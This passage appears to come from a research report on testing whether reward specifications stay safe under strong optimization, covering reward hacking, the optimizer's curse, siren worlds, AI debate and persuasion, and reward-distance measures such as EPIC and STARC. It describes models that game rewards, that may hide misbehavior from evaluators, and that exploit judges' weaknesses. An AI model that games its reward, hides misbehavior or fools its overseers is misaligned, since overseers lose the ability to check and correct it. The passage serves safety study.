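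Finding a bad outcome is not conclusive either. Testers who stop searching once they find Plan 4 may reject a specification that would have led the optimizer to Plan 5, so they should keep looking for outcomes that score higher.

### Testing each generation for the next

If AI systems improve gradually, developers may not need to find every failure at once. Each generation would be only slightly more capable than the last, so developers could use current systems to search for the next generation's failures and fix them in time.

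METR used similar reasoning in its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously concluded that incremental improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from systems copying themselves outside human control. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be such an improvement, with no risky changes in how OpenAI had built or trained it. The model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

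The experiments by Pan and colleagues show how this kind of inference can go wrong. Testers who saw only the smaller networks would have had no reason to predict that a larger one would keep cars from joining the highway. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends cannot catch every case of reward hacking. They also tried to detect problematic agents automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every detector they report did little better than guessing on at least one task.

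The same experiments give some support to testing each new system directly before release, instead of assuming it will behave like the old one. Pan and colleagues discovered the abrupt changes by training larger agents in a simulator, where failures did not affect real commuters. They could detect the changes because they had written down the true reward and could measure when it fell.

In a simple calculation, too, gradual improvement can produce an abrupt change. Suppose each generation of optimizer can carry out a slightly larger version of Plan 4, again with output equal to harm and a weight of 0.97. As long as the largest version does no more than 676 units of harm, the optimizer chooses Plan 1, which is worth 20 and scores 20.3. At 677 units, Plan 4 scores 0.03 × 677, or 20.31, so the optimizer switches to it. The specified score rises by only 0.01, while the intended value falls from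 20 to 0.

Testers could anticipate this if they examined the runner-up as well as the winner. When the largest version does 600 units of harm, it already scores 18 and is worth nothing, and its score rises with every generation. Searches could therefore report several of the highest-scoring outcomes. But this warns testers only when the next system chooses a larger version of something the present system can already find, not when it thinks of a completely new plan.

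Yudkowsky also objects that early failures are likely to be mild and easy to fix, so developers who rely on experiments will come to believe they have solved the problem, even if a later system could find a way around each fix. They could then infer little about the next generation of systems from a record of successful fixes, unless the fixes were general limits rather than bans on single strategies.

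Testing each generation works only while the tests still reveal what the system would do. METR could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. METR was somewhat reassured that it had caught Sol's bad behavior, since more serious misbehavior would probably have been visible too. But if future models showed much less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to hide it.

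### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point

Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know in advance how much optimization a flawed specification can withstand. They begin by observing that the formal objective used in training differs from what developers want, because nobody can fully express human preferences as a formula. The trained system also fails to satisfy that objective exactly, because its data, size and training time are limited.

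Maier and colleagues then rely on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on what happens when an optimizer selects ever higher scores. Further optimization remains useful if very large errors in the scores are less common than very large true values, but it eventually becomes useless or harmful if they are more common. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell which case applies, because knowing how the errors are distributed would require a formula for what the developers really want. They think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose systems.

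Large, rare errors are hard to anticipate. Suppose a specification scores almost every plan correctly on a scale from 0 to 10, but gives 100 points to one plan in a million that is worthless. An optimizer that compares a thousand plans will almost certainly choose a good one, but if it compares ten million, it will almost certainly choose a worthless one. The chance of coming across an overrated plan passes one half at around 700,000 plans, or around 700 million if the errors are a thousand times rarer. Testers who looked at a thousand plans would probably see no errors in either case, so they could not tell which error rate the specification had.

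The argument is strongest as a warning against trying to calculate the breaking point from the specification alone. But people can recognize a bad outcome without a formula for what they want, so developers can run increasingly strong optimizers in a simulation and ask people to judge the results. If the true value collapses, the developers have found the breaking point for that simulation before releasing anything. The test could still fail if the simulation leaves something out or the judges are fooled, but neither problem comes from lacking a formula.

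Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. Their case for the harmful default is that errors can grow in any of the many directions the specification leaves free. That makes large errors possible, but how they compare with true values also depends on how common large true values are. A more capable optimizer may find Plan 5 as well as Plan 4. If a reliable cap limits the error in any score, the loss is also limited, however strong the optimizer becomes. In four of the nine cases Pan and colleagues studied, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. These were small simulations, so they don't show what would happen with far more capable systems, but they show that a flawed specification need not produce worse outcomes as networks grow within a given range.

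Maier and colleagues recommend setting a firm limit on optimization, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the size of the model. But if developers have no idea how much optimization would cause a collapse, they cannot know whether they have left a margin. To choose a limit, they need some evidence about how much optimization is safe, such as a range in which careful testing has found no collapse.

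Testers can get a margin by searching harder than the released system will be able to. In the case with one worthless plan in a million, testers who let the optimizer compare ten million plans would almost certainly find the fault. If the released system could compare only ten thousand, its chance of finding a worthless plan would be about 1 percent. Developers of the most capable models usually have no stronger model to test with, but they can give the same model more time, attempts and tools in testing than it will have after release.

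## Judging the outcomes that the search finds

Once a search has found the outcome that an optimizer would choose under an altered specification, someone has to decide whether that outcome is good. This was easy for the production plans, because a formula gave their value, and for the flooded workshop, because a flood is obviously bad. The outcomes that a strong optimizer finds may be harder to judge.

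Suppose a specification rewards total happiness, and the search finds a world where people reproduce by splitting in two, like amoebas. Both halves keep the original person's memories. A trillion people live there, each with a life only slightly better than no life at all.

Judges could struggle with this outcome for three reasons. They may not understand what such a world would be like. They may understand it but have no reliable sense of how good it is. Or they may each be sure of their verdict and still disagree. More detail can help judges who don't understand the outcome, but it won't settle a disagreement between judges who understand it perfectly and value different things.

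### Filling in the missing details

In *Real People*, Kathleen Wilkes (1988) criticized philosophers for using imaginary cases, such as people who split or surgeons who move half a brain into another body, to study what makes someone the same person over time. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) explains that Wilkes thought such cases should meet the standards of a real experiment, which changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. But if people could split, much else would change too. In one of her examples, a university might double in size every few days. When a description leaves such matters open, readers fill them in themselves, so two people who disagree about a case may be picturing different worlds.

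Wilkes thought this left philosophers with two bad options. They can imagine the case in our world, where biology makes it impossible, or in a very different one, where "we do not know what we would want to say about anything".

Testers can partly avoid this problem. If they have estimated the reachable set correctly, every outcome in it is possible, and they can use a good simulation to find out what happens to the universities. But each detail the simulation adds may make the world less familiar, and so harder to judge. Wilkes recommended studying real cases instead. Testers could look for real cases that share a feature with the outcome, though probably no single case will share all its features.

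Simon Beck, in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, replies that Wilkes made two mistakes. He thinks an imaginary case tests whether our own concept of a person can make sense of another world, so we don't need to know how its inhabitants use the word. He also thinks a case only has to count against one theory, not support another. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* rejects the first point because Wilkes wanted the details in order to isolate a single change, whatever the inhabitants might say.

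Beck's other point suits a sensitivity check, because testers use outcomes mainly to reject specifications. But the judges still have to be right when they call an outcome terrible.

### Whether people can judge strange cases

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that people usually judge ordinary situations well, including ones they only read about, but are much worse at judging the cases that philosophers invent. In most of the cases that researchers have studied, people's answers vary between demographic groups or with how the case is presented. In the trolley cases, for example, someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one, and people's answers depend on the order in which they read the versions. Machery acknowledges that these effects are rarely very large, but says they can combine. He concludes that philosophers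 should suspend judgment about a case unless they know that people judge it reliably.

Machery's explanation matters even more for a sensitivity check. Philosophical cases tend to be unusual, to mix the point at issue with irrelevant details, and to separate properties that normally go together. A strong optimizer with a flawed specification is likely to produce outcomes like this. For example, smiles normally belong to happy people, but an optimizer could manufacture smiles without any people. If he is right, human judgment is least reliable for some of the outcomes that testers most need to evaluate.

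Asking people to reflect or hiring ethicists may not help much. Machery cites experiments in which prompting people to reflect rarely, if ever, changed their judgments. He also argues that philosophers have no special expertise in judging such cases.

Two reviewers of Machery's book think he goes too far. Margot Strohminger points out that his own argument seems to rely on judgments about cases, such as whether a given amount of variation makes a judgment unreliable. He could avoid this by defining a "case" more narrowly, but his conclusion would then affect much less of philosophy. Jonathan Lewis objects that Machery assumes, without evidence, that people agree about everyday situations. If they don't, judgments about strange cases may be no less reliable than judgments about ordinary ones. That would weaken Machery's argument, but testers would then have reason to doubt both kinds of judgment.

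Testers can measure some of this unreliability by describing the same outcome in several ways, changing the order in which judges see the outcomes, and recruiting judges from different backgrounds. They should not rely on a verdict that changes, and even one that stays the same could be a mistake that everyone makes. But many verdicts will easily pass these tests. For example, judges can tell without a theory of value that a security system has failed if thieves have emptied the building.

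Judges also have few chances to learn from their mistakes. John Broome (2004), in *Weighing Lives*, compares moral theory with engineering. If an engineer gets a calculation wrong, the bridge falls. A moral mistake may do far more damage, but no later event will reveal it.

### Very large numbers

The world of people who split also contains a trillion lives that are barely worth living. Philosophers have argued for decades about the *Repugnant Conclusion*, which holds that a large enough population of such lives would be better than ten billion excellent ones. Many people find this absurd, but some philosophers doubt that anyone's reaction to such large numbers is reliable.

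In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Theron Pummer (2013) calls these philosophers large number sceptics and counts Broome and Michael Huemer among them. Broome argues that even the best philosophers cannot intuitively grasp tens of billions of people, so they should not trust their intuitions about populations of that size. Some sceptics suggest that people would change their minds if they could really imagine the numbers.

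Pummer tests this idea by comparing two years of torture with a large number of very mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person. Many people think no number of hangnail pains could be worse than the torture. A sceptic would say they are picturing hundreds of years of hangnail pain when they should be picturing billions.

Pummer replies by starting with amounts that people can imagine. The torture seems worse than 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of hangnail pain. He argues that if some larger amount would change people's minds, they should become less confident as the amount grows. Many people don't, so they have some reason to think that they would give the same answer for any amount.

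This works only if people would notice themselves approaching the point where they would change their minds. Suppose that point is ten billion years of hangnail pain. Going from 4 years to 128 covers about one 80-millionth of the distance, and nobody could detect such a small change in their own confidence. So we would expect people's confidence to stay steady over amounts they can imagine, whether or not the point exists.

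The sceptics may still be wrong. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, finds the arguments of Broome, Huemer and others unconvincing. But testers should be careful about using intuition to judge an outcome whose value depends on population size.

Some comparisons don't require a feel for large numbers. As Pummer notes, seven billion hangnail pains are worse than a hundred thousand, because more pain is worse when everything else is equal. Testers can reason this way when outcomes differ only in number, but not when they also differ in quality, as a trillion poor lives and a billion good ones do.

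### When judges disagree

If judges give an outcome different scores, testers need to know why. They can ask each judge to describe the outcome, which shows whether the judges are all picturing the same thing. They can also ask each judge to score it again a few weeks later. If a judge's own scores vary as much as the scores of different judges, the judges are probably unsure. If each judge gives the same score twice but the judges differ from one another, they may really disagree.

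Machery thinks philosophers should suspend judgment when the people who disagree are equally well placed to judge, because none of them has good reason to be confident. He also thinks they should suspend judgment when people only seem to disagree because they use a word such as "cause" differently, since philosophers then need to find out which meaning is worth studying.

Testers have a more practical reason to record disagreement. If half the judges score an outcome at 10 and the other half at −10, the average is 0, the same as for an outcome that everybody finds unimportant. A tester who recorded only the average would miss that half the judges think the specification would lead to something bad.

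### Why the best-looking outcome disappoints

Even judges who are right on average can mislead testers who pick out their highest scores. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explain this with three options that are all worth exactly 0. Someone estimates the value of each, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three will usually be one that came out too high. On average, it is 0.85 above the truth. With more options, there are more chances of a large error:

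| Number of equally good options | Average error in the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The direction of the error does not depend on assuming a normal distribution. Yakov Ben-Haim gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's. The truly best option's estimate is right on average, and its true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. So on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

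The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment falls to 0.54, and if they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it is only 0.07. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after finding an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00, which made the problem seem to disappear much faster than it does.

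Errors that affect every option equally do not produce the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the higher estimate is half a point above the truth on average. If both estimates always have the same error, they are equal, and whichever one is chosen is right on average.

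The curse can also distort the measurement of loss, the difference in value between the best reachable outcome and the one the specification picks. Suppose testers ask judges to score 1,000 equally good outcomes, and take the highest score as the value of the best one. The true loss is 0 whichever outcome the specification picks, but the testers will measure an average loss of 3.24 standard deviations. Asking new judges to rescore the top-scoring outcome removes the errors peculiar to the first judges, but not any mistake that both groups make.

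Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a *prior*, which is what people would have expected before they saw the estimate. Suppose judges expect outcomes to be worth about 10, with a standard deviation of 2. They score a familiar outcome at 12, with a typical error of 1, and a strange one at 20, with a typical error of 10. If the prior and the errors are normally distributed, the correction lowers the familiar outcome's score to 11.6 and the strange one's to 10.4. The familiar outcome now looks better because the judges' score for the strange one is so imprecise.

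Ben-Haim asks where people are supposed to get these priors. Strange outcomes may vary much more than ordinary ones, as Plans 4 and 5 do in the example. If the judges expect strange outcomes to vary with a standard deviation of 100, the strange outcome gets a corrected score of 19.9 and looks better again. To correct their judgment of an unfamiliar outcome, the judges need to know how much such outcomes vary, and they have had little chance to learn this.

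### Outcomes that are good at looking good

The optimizer's curse can come from random errors alone. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a worse problem, in which a search finds an outcome because the outcome exploits the judges' particular weaknesses.

Armstrong imagines a malicious AI system that can act only by showing people designs for future worlds. If people approve a design, the system will carry it out exactly. Its best strategy is to design a world that people find irresistible on inspection, and to hide terrible suffering in details they will never check. Armstrong calls such a world a *siren world*.

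He then removes the malicious system. If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds for the one that inspectors like best might find it, even though nobody designed it to deceive them. The search may also find what Armstrong calls a *marketing world*, which is optimized to seem good but needn't hide anything terrible. If the inspectors look for signs of happiness, a world of puppets that constantly act happy could score higher than a world of really happy people, who don't show it all the time.

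Siren worlds may be much rarer than good worlds, because hiding suffering takes effort. That would help testers who choose at random among the worlds that pass inspection, but not testers who choose the highest-scoring world, because one siren world can outscore any number of good ones. Some readers of Armstrong's argument asked why the most appealing world should be a bad one, when a truly excellent world might be just as appealing. Armstrong shows that a very high score doesn't establish that a world is good, but he doesn't show how often the highest-scoring world is bad.

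Armstrong suggests searching less. If siren worlds are much rarer than acceptable ones, a small search could find an acceptable world without coming across a siren world. But if testers search less than the released system will, they may miss the outcome it would choose. It is safer for them to search as hard as they can for outcomes that the *specification* scores highly, and use the judges only to assess what they find.

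Judging the outcomes works if the judges and the specification make different mistakes. Given Plans 1 to 4 and a specification that gives harm a weight of 0.97, the optimizer chooses Plan 4, which is worth nothing. Judges who overlook 3 percent of all output will think that Plan 4 is worth −30 and reject it. Judges who overlook 3 percent of all harm make the same mistake as the specification, so they will think that Plan 4 is worth 30, compared with 20.3 for Plan 1, and approve it.

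Specifications learned from people's ratings are especially vulnerable, because they can inherit the raters' mistakes. The risk for other checks depends on what the testers search for:

| How testers run the check | Does the search favor outcomes that fool the judges? |
|---|---|
| They optimize a handwritten specification, and people judge the result once | Only if the specification and the judges make similar mistakes |
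| They optimize a specification learned from ratings, and similar people judge the result | Yes, wherever the specification has learned the raters' mistakes |
| They search for the outcome that judges like best | Yes |
| They keep changing the specification until judges approve the result | Yes, and more so with each attempt |
| They search for the outcome that judges like least | No, but it favors outcomes that look worse than they are |
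| They ask people to judge a random sample of outcomes | No, but the sample may miss the outcome an optimizer would choose |

### Help from AI judges

AI systems can read more than people can, so they might notice things that human judges would miss. One proposal is *critique*, in which a model points out possible flaws in an outcome and a person checks them. Another is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which made the better case. Its supporters hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

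Suppose the description of a plan has a million parts, and one of them hides a serious harm. No person could check them all. One model defends the plan as safe, and another identifies which half of the description contains the problem. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 20 rounds only one part is left for a person to read. A person who can check only one part may therefore be able to judge the whole plan.

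Debate between two models should help most when judges don't understand an outcome, because a hidden harm is a fact that one of the models can point out. It may help less when judges understand an outcome but don't know how to value it. Two models could argue indefinitely about whether a trillion poor lives are better than a billion good ones without reaching a claim that settles the question. The judge would still have to rely on the same intuitions as before the debate.

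*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how skilled these advocates might be. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

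The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, but the AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

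The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Participants were poor at noticing when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

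This is a serious problem for any check in which a single AI system explains an outcome to human judges. It is weaker evidence against debate, because the AI systems had no opponent to point out their false claims. The participants were also giving opinions about policies, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues give testers reason to limit how much an AI adviser can write and to check its claims separately, though a limit also leaves the adviser less room for true and useful information.

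The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. Testers could therefore ask judges to confirm an important verdict later, though by then the judges may also have forgotten good arguments.

Testers might instead let an AI system make the judgment itself. If they train it on people's ratings of ordinary outcomes, they can confirm that it agrees with people about other ordinary outcomes. But this says little about how it will judge a very different one. Suppose two AI judges have learned to value populations of up to a thousand equally happy people. One values a population of N people at N, and the other at

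N / (1 + N / 1,000,000)

For a thousand people, the two judges' answers are 1,000 and 999, so no realistic set of human ratings could show which is closer to what people think. For a trillion people, the first judge's answer is a trillion and the second's is about a million. The ratings do not determine which judge is right, so the answer the testers get will depend on how training happened to make the judge extrapolate beyond them.

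An AI judge trained this way extends human judgments beyond the cases that people rated, much as Pummer does with hangnails, but without stating the assumption behind the extension. Its judgments of extraordinary outcomes are therefore not independent evidence. The judge may still find facts that people overlooked, and people can check those facts themselves.

Using several AI judges helps only if their errors differ. If half the variance in each judge's error comes from something they all share, such as similar training data, averaging ten judges' scores reduces the typical error by only 26 percent, and no number of judges could reduce it by as much as 30 percent.

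Testers can measure part of this problem by hiding known harms in descriptions of unusual outcomes and counting how many judges miss the same ones. They cannot use a similar test to check how well judges assess an outcome's value, because nobody knows the correct value of, for example, a world where people split in two.

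## What a check can say about outcomes it did not examine

Even perfect judges can assess only the outcomes that testers show them. Suppose one in every 10,000 reachable outcomes is terrible, and the specification scores these outcomes higher than any others. Testers who examine 3,000 outcomes at random have a 74 percent chance of seeing no terrible ones (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). An optimizer that draws a million outcomes from the same pool and takes the highest-scoring one will almost certainly choose a terrible one, because the chance that all million draws are fine is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

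A random test that finds no bad outcomes still puts a likely upper limit on how common they are. If 0.1 percent of outcomes were bad, 3,000 random draws would miss them all only about 5 percent of the time. Testers who find none in 3,000 draws can therefore be 95 percent confident that the share is below 0.1 percent. At that confidence level, the limit after n draws with no bad outcomes is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million such draws.

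Whether the share of bad outcomes is low enough depends on how many outcomes the optimizer compares. If it takes the best of 1,000 draws, its chance of choosing a bad outcome is at most 1,000 times that share. With a share of 0.1 percent, the limit is 100 percent, which rules nothing out. To be 95 percent confident that the optimizer has no more than a 5 percent chance of choosing a bad outcome, testers need about 58 draws, none of them bad, for every draw the optimizer will make. That is about 58 million draws for an optimizer that compares a million outcomes.

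These figures also depend on the optimizer drawing from the same pool as the testers, which it may not do. For example, developers who train a chatbot on people's preferences fit its reward function to comparisons between sampled answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that the chatbot may then drift away from such answers and exploit the function's weaknesses.

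### Specifications that pass and still choose the worst outcome

Cross and colleagues, whose Pareto frontier theorem dealt with badly weighed attributes, also study specifications that agree with the intended value almost everywhere. They call a specification catastrophic if, for every kind of optimizer, the expected intended value falls to that of the worst possible state as the optimizer gets stronger.

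In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and every score lies between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best imaginable). The developers can guarantee that the specification gives the wrong score to no more than a certain share of the states. Theorem 4.1 shows that if people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic specification can meet this guarantee whenever it allows even one wrong score. One such specification matches the intended value in every state except the worst, which it gives a score of 1.

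Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a railway junction. An AI agent controls two switches, each of which can make one train turn. Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Intended value | Score by the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
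| Both trains turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The specification is correct for three of the four settings, but an optimizer that follows it will crash the trains. Testers could easily check all four settings, but the number of settings doubles with each added switch. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, and a test of 3,000 chosen at random would miss a single wrong one 99.7 percent of the time.

Theorem 4.2 gives a more encouraging result for worlds where some states are perfect and the states have at least three different values. In these worlds, a catastrophic specification must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. No score can exceed 1, so the worst state can outscore the perfect states only if the specification lowers all of their scores. If 100 states out of 1,000 are perfect, a catastrophic specification must be wrong about at least 101, and a random test of 50 states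 would find an error more than 99 percent of the time.

The reassurance depends on two details of the model. First, a specification counts as catastrophic only if it leads to a ruinous outcome under every optimizer. Suppose a specification raises the worst state's score to 1 and leaves the perfect states alone, so that they all tie. It isn't catastrophic by this definition, but an optimizer that breaks ties in favor of the worst state will choose that state every time. Second, the model caps scores at 1. If a specification can give the worst state a score of 2, a single error is again enough to make it catastrophic, and learned reward functions often have no cap.

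Most real quantities vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also consider worlds with infinitely many states. Here the developers guarantee that the specification is unlikely to be wrong about a randomly drawn state by more than a small tolerance. Theorem 5.1 shows that a catastrophic specification can meet this guarantee for any tolerance above zero and any permitted chance above zero of exceeding it. The theorem holds for any distribution that spreads probability smoothly over the states instead of concentrating it on particular ones.

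The proof constructs such a specification from the intended value in four steps:

1. Raise the lowest scores slightly and lower the highest ones slightly, by less than the tolerance.
2. At the worst state, add a narrow spike that reaches 1.
3. Somewhere else, add a narrow dip that reaches 0, because the model requires scores to cover the full range.
4. Make the spike and the dip so narrow that a random draw is unlikely enough to land in either.

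The worst state is now the only one that scores 1, so a strong enough optimizer ends up there.

A spike in the score can be too narrow for random tests to find reliably. Suppose the specification for the heater, which can hold a room between 15 and 35 degrees, is correct except within a thousandth of a degree of 35, the worst temperature, where the score climbs to the maximum. Testers who try 3,000 temperatures at random have an 86 percent chance of missing the spike.

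Anyone testing a heater would think to try 35 degrees, but someone testing a system with thousands of settings may not know which combination is worst. Even checking the worst combination every time would help little, because a spike right beside it would lead to an almost equally bad outcome.

A spike that testers can't find by random sampling is also hard for an optimizer to find that way, unless it draws far more samples. An optimizer that improves its plan in small steps won't find the spike either, unless it happens to start on its slope. The theorem describes what happens as optimization grows without limit, and a real system may never get that far. A system that can work out how its score is produced is a greater danger, because it doesn't need luck to find the spike. A security system, for example, might work this out by studying its own cameras.

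### Why agreement everywhere is hard to establish

A stronger guarantee would exclude these cases. If the specification is never wrong by more than 0.1 about any reachable outcome, the 2e result limits the loss to 0.2, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the optimizer cannot choose the worst outcome when the best is reachable. But random sampling cannot establish this guarantee, because a spike in the error can always fall between the samples.

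Testers can put an upper limit on the error at outcomes they did not test if they know how quickly the error can change between similar outcomes. Suppose they know that the error in the heater's score changes by at most 10 points per degree. If they run 201 tests, one every tenth of a degree from 15 to 35, every temperature in that range is within 0.05 degrees of one they have tested. The error at any temperature in that range can then exceed the largest error they measured by at most 0.5 points.

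The number of tests grows very quickly with the number of things the system controls. A machine with ten dials, each with the same range and spacing, would need about 10²³ tests. The testers also cannot confirm from their samples that the error changes slowly, because it could spike between two samples without affecting either. They have to work this out from the specification, which is easy for a short formula and hard for a large neural network. They also need to know how quickly the intended value can change between outcomes that look alike.

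### From the distance between specifications to the loss

In reinforcement learning, a reward function usually scores *transitions*. A transition consists of a state, the action an agent takes there and the state that follows. Gleave and colleagues measure how far apart two such functions are with a method called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential shaping, the additions that cancel out over a run and so don't affect the best behavior. It then draws transitions from a *coverage distribution*, which the testers choose, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions' rewards. The distance is

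D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

Theorem 4.9 uses this distance to limit the loss from optimizing one function when the other is the true one:

loss ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards, and γ, which is below 1, is the discount factor for each step a reward is delayed. For an agent that is optimal for either function, no transition may be more than K times as likely at any step of its run as it is in the test's coverage distribution.

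Suppose an optimal agent makes a certain transition half the time at some step, but that transition comes up only once in a million draws from the coverage distribution. Then K is at least 500,000. If ‖R‖ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit on the loss is at least 80 million times the distance. To guarantee a loss below 1, the correlation would have to be within 3 parts in 10¹⁶ of perfect, which is about the smallest difference that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. If the coverage distribution never includes the transition, no value of K is large enough, so the theorem gives no limit.

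Testers can avoid that last problem in a finite environment by drawing every conceivable transition equally often, but K may then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 10 million for 10 actions and 1,000 states. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out impossible ones. Testers would get the tightest limit by sampling the transitions that optimal agents make, but finding those agents is often impractical, and testers measure the distance partly to avoid having to find them.

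They also built a reward function to defeat their own method. In their simulated maze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The function, which they named Mirage, equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They compared Mirage and several learned reward functions with the true reward, using three ways of drawing transitions:

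| Source of the transitions | Distance of Mirage | Distance of a function learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| An agent moving at random | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| An expert agent | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.057 |

Mirage looks like the better specification when the data come from the random agent alone or the expert alone. But new agents trained on it earned an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for agents trained on the function learned from preferences and −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Neither source exposed the fault, because the random agent rarely reached the distant spot and the expert went straight to the goal. The mixture exposed it because the expert's moves took the agent around the wall and the random moves took it off the path.

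A better choice of samples can make a large difference, but a mixture of random and expert moves won't expose every fault. These researchers also knew there was a fault to find. They conclude that any test that treats a reward function as a black box can predict behavior only on the transitions it visits.

### Using knowledge of what the environment allows

Sampling too broadly causes a different problem. EPIC removes potential shaping by pairing states at random, including pairs that no real transition could connect. For example, a pair might require a home robot to teleport across a room. A reward function learned from real data was not trained on such transitions, so the rewards it gives them are close to arbitrary.

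Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD, a method that uses a model of the environment to predict which states could come next. DARD removes potential shaping in much the same way as EPIC, but mostly uses transitions that could happen. As a check, they made a function that was equivalent to the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. EPIC gave distances of up to 0.64 between this function and the true reward, while DARD gave 0.

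The difference also affected learned reward functions. In a simulated robot-arm task, agents trained on one learned function earned an average of 82.3, about the same as agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on another earned only 32.8. When the researchers drew transitions from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was smaller for the second function (0.165) than for the first (0.182), even though the second produced worse agents. The DARD distance was correctly smaller for the first function (0.050) than for the second (0.064).

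DARD's advantage depends on the environment staying much the same after deployment. Noise can also distort its results when all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves a tiny distance at each step. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove any limit on the loss.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) provides such a limit, using a family of distances that also take the environment into account. The method first removes potential shaping and a second harmless kind of difference, which changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. An agent that maximizes its average reward has no reason to prefer an action that always earns 5 over one that earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The method then rescales both reward functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The distance is 0 exactly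 when the two functions rank every way of behaving in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues express the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst results any behavior could achieve. They consider every switch from one behavior to another that the system's specification rates at least as highly. In a given environment, the worst loss lies between two constant multiples of the distance, so a small loss is guaranteed if and only if the distance is small. No distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, but STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment first.

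EPIC provides neither guarantee. Its limit depends on the overall size of the rewards, which may be much larger than anything the agent can gain or lose. Suppose two specifications agree that teleporting is worth 1,000 points but disagree about which of two houses should get a parcel, a choice worth 1 point. If the comparison includes teleporting, the specifications look almost identical. But the robot cannot teleport, so it can only choose a house, and it chooses the wrong one. EPIC can also give false alarms. Skalse and colleagues prove that some pairs of reward functions have an EPIC distance above 0 even though they rank all behavior identically in every environment. DARD can also give false alarms in a particular environment, because it still includes some impossible transitions.

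In practice the improvement was moderate. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between the distance separating two reward functions and the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. Another version of STARC reached 0.873.

The theorems apply to finite environments and exact distances. In large environments, testers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate may be poor. When Skalse and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent functions was about 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate for a function that also rewarded the arm for approaching a second target was 1.26, so the two estimates were at least in the right order. But if the samples never include a spot like the one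 in Mirage, the estimate won't reflect it, even though the theorem holds for the exact distance.

All three methods also need something to compare the specification with. Researchers who set up a benchmark can write down the true reward, but designers who don't have the true reward can only compare learned functions with one another. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar functions is more likely to be correct, especially if different methods produced them. But these functions may all share a mistake, just as retrained versions may.

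### Forecasting rare failures

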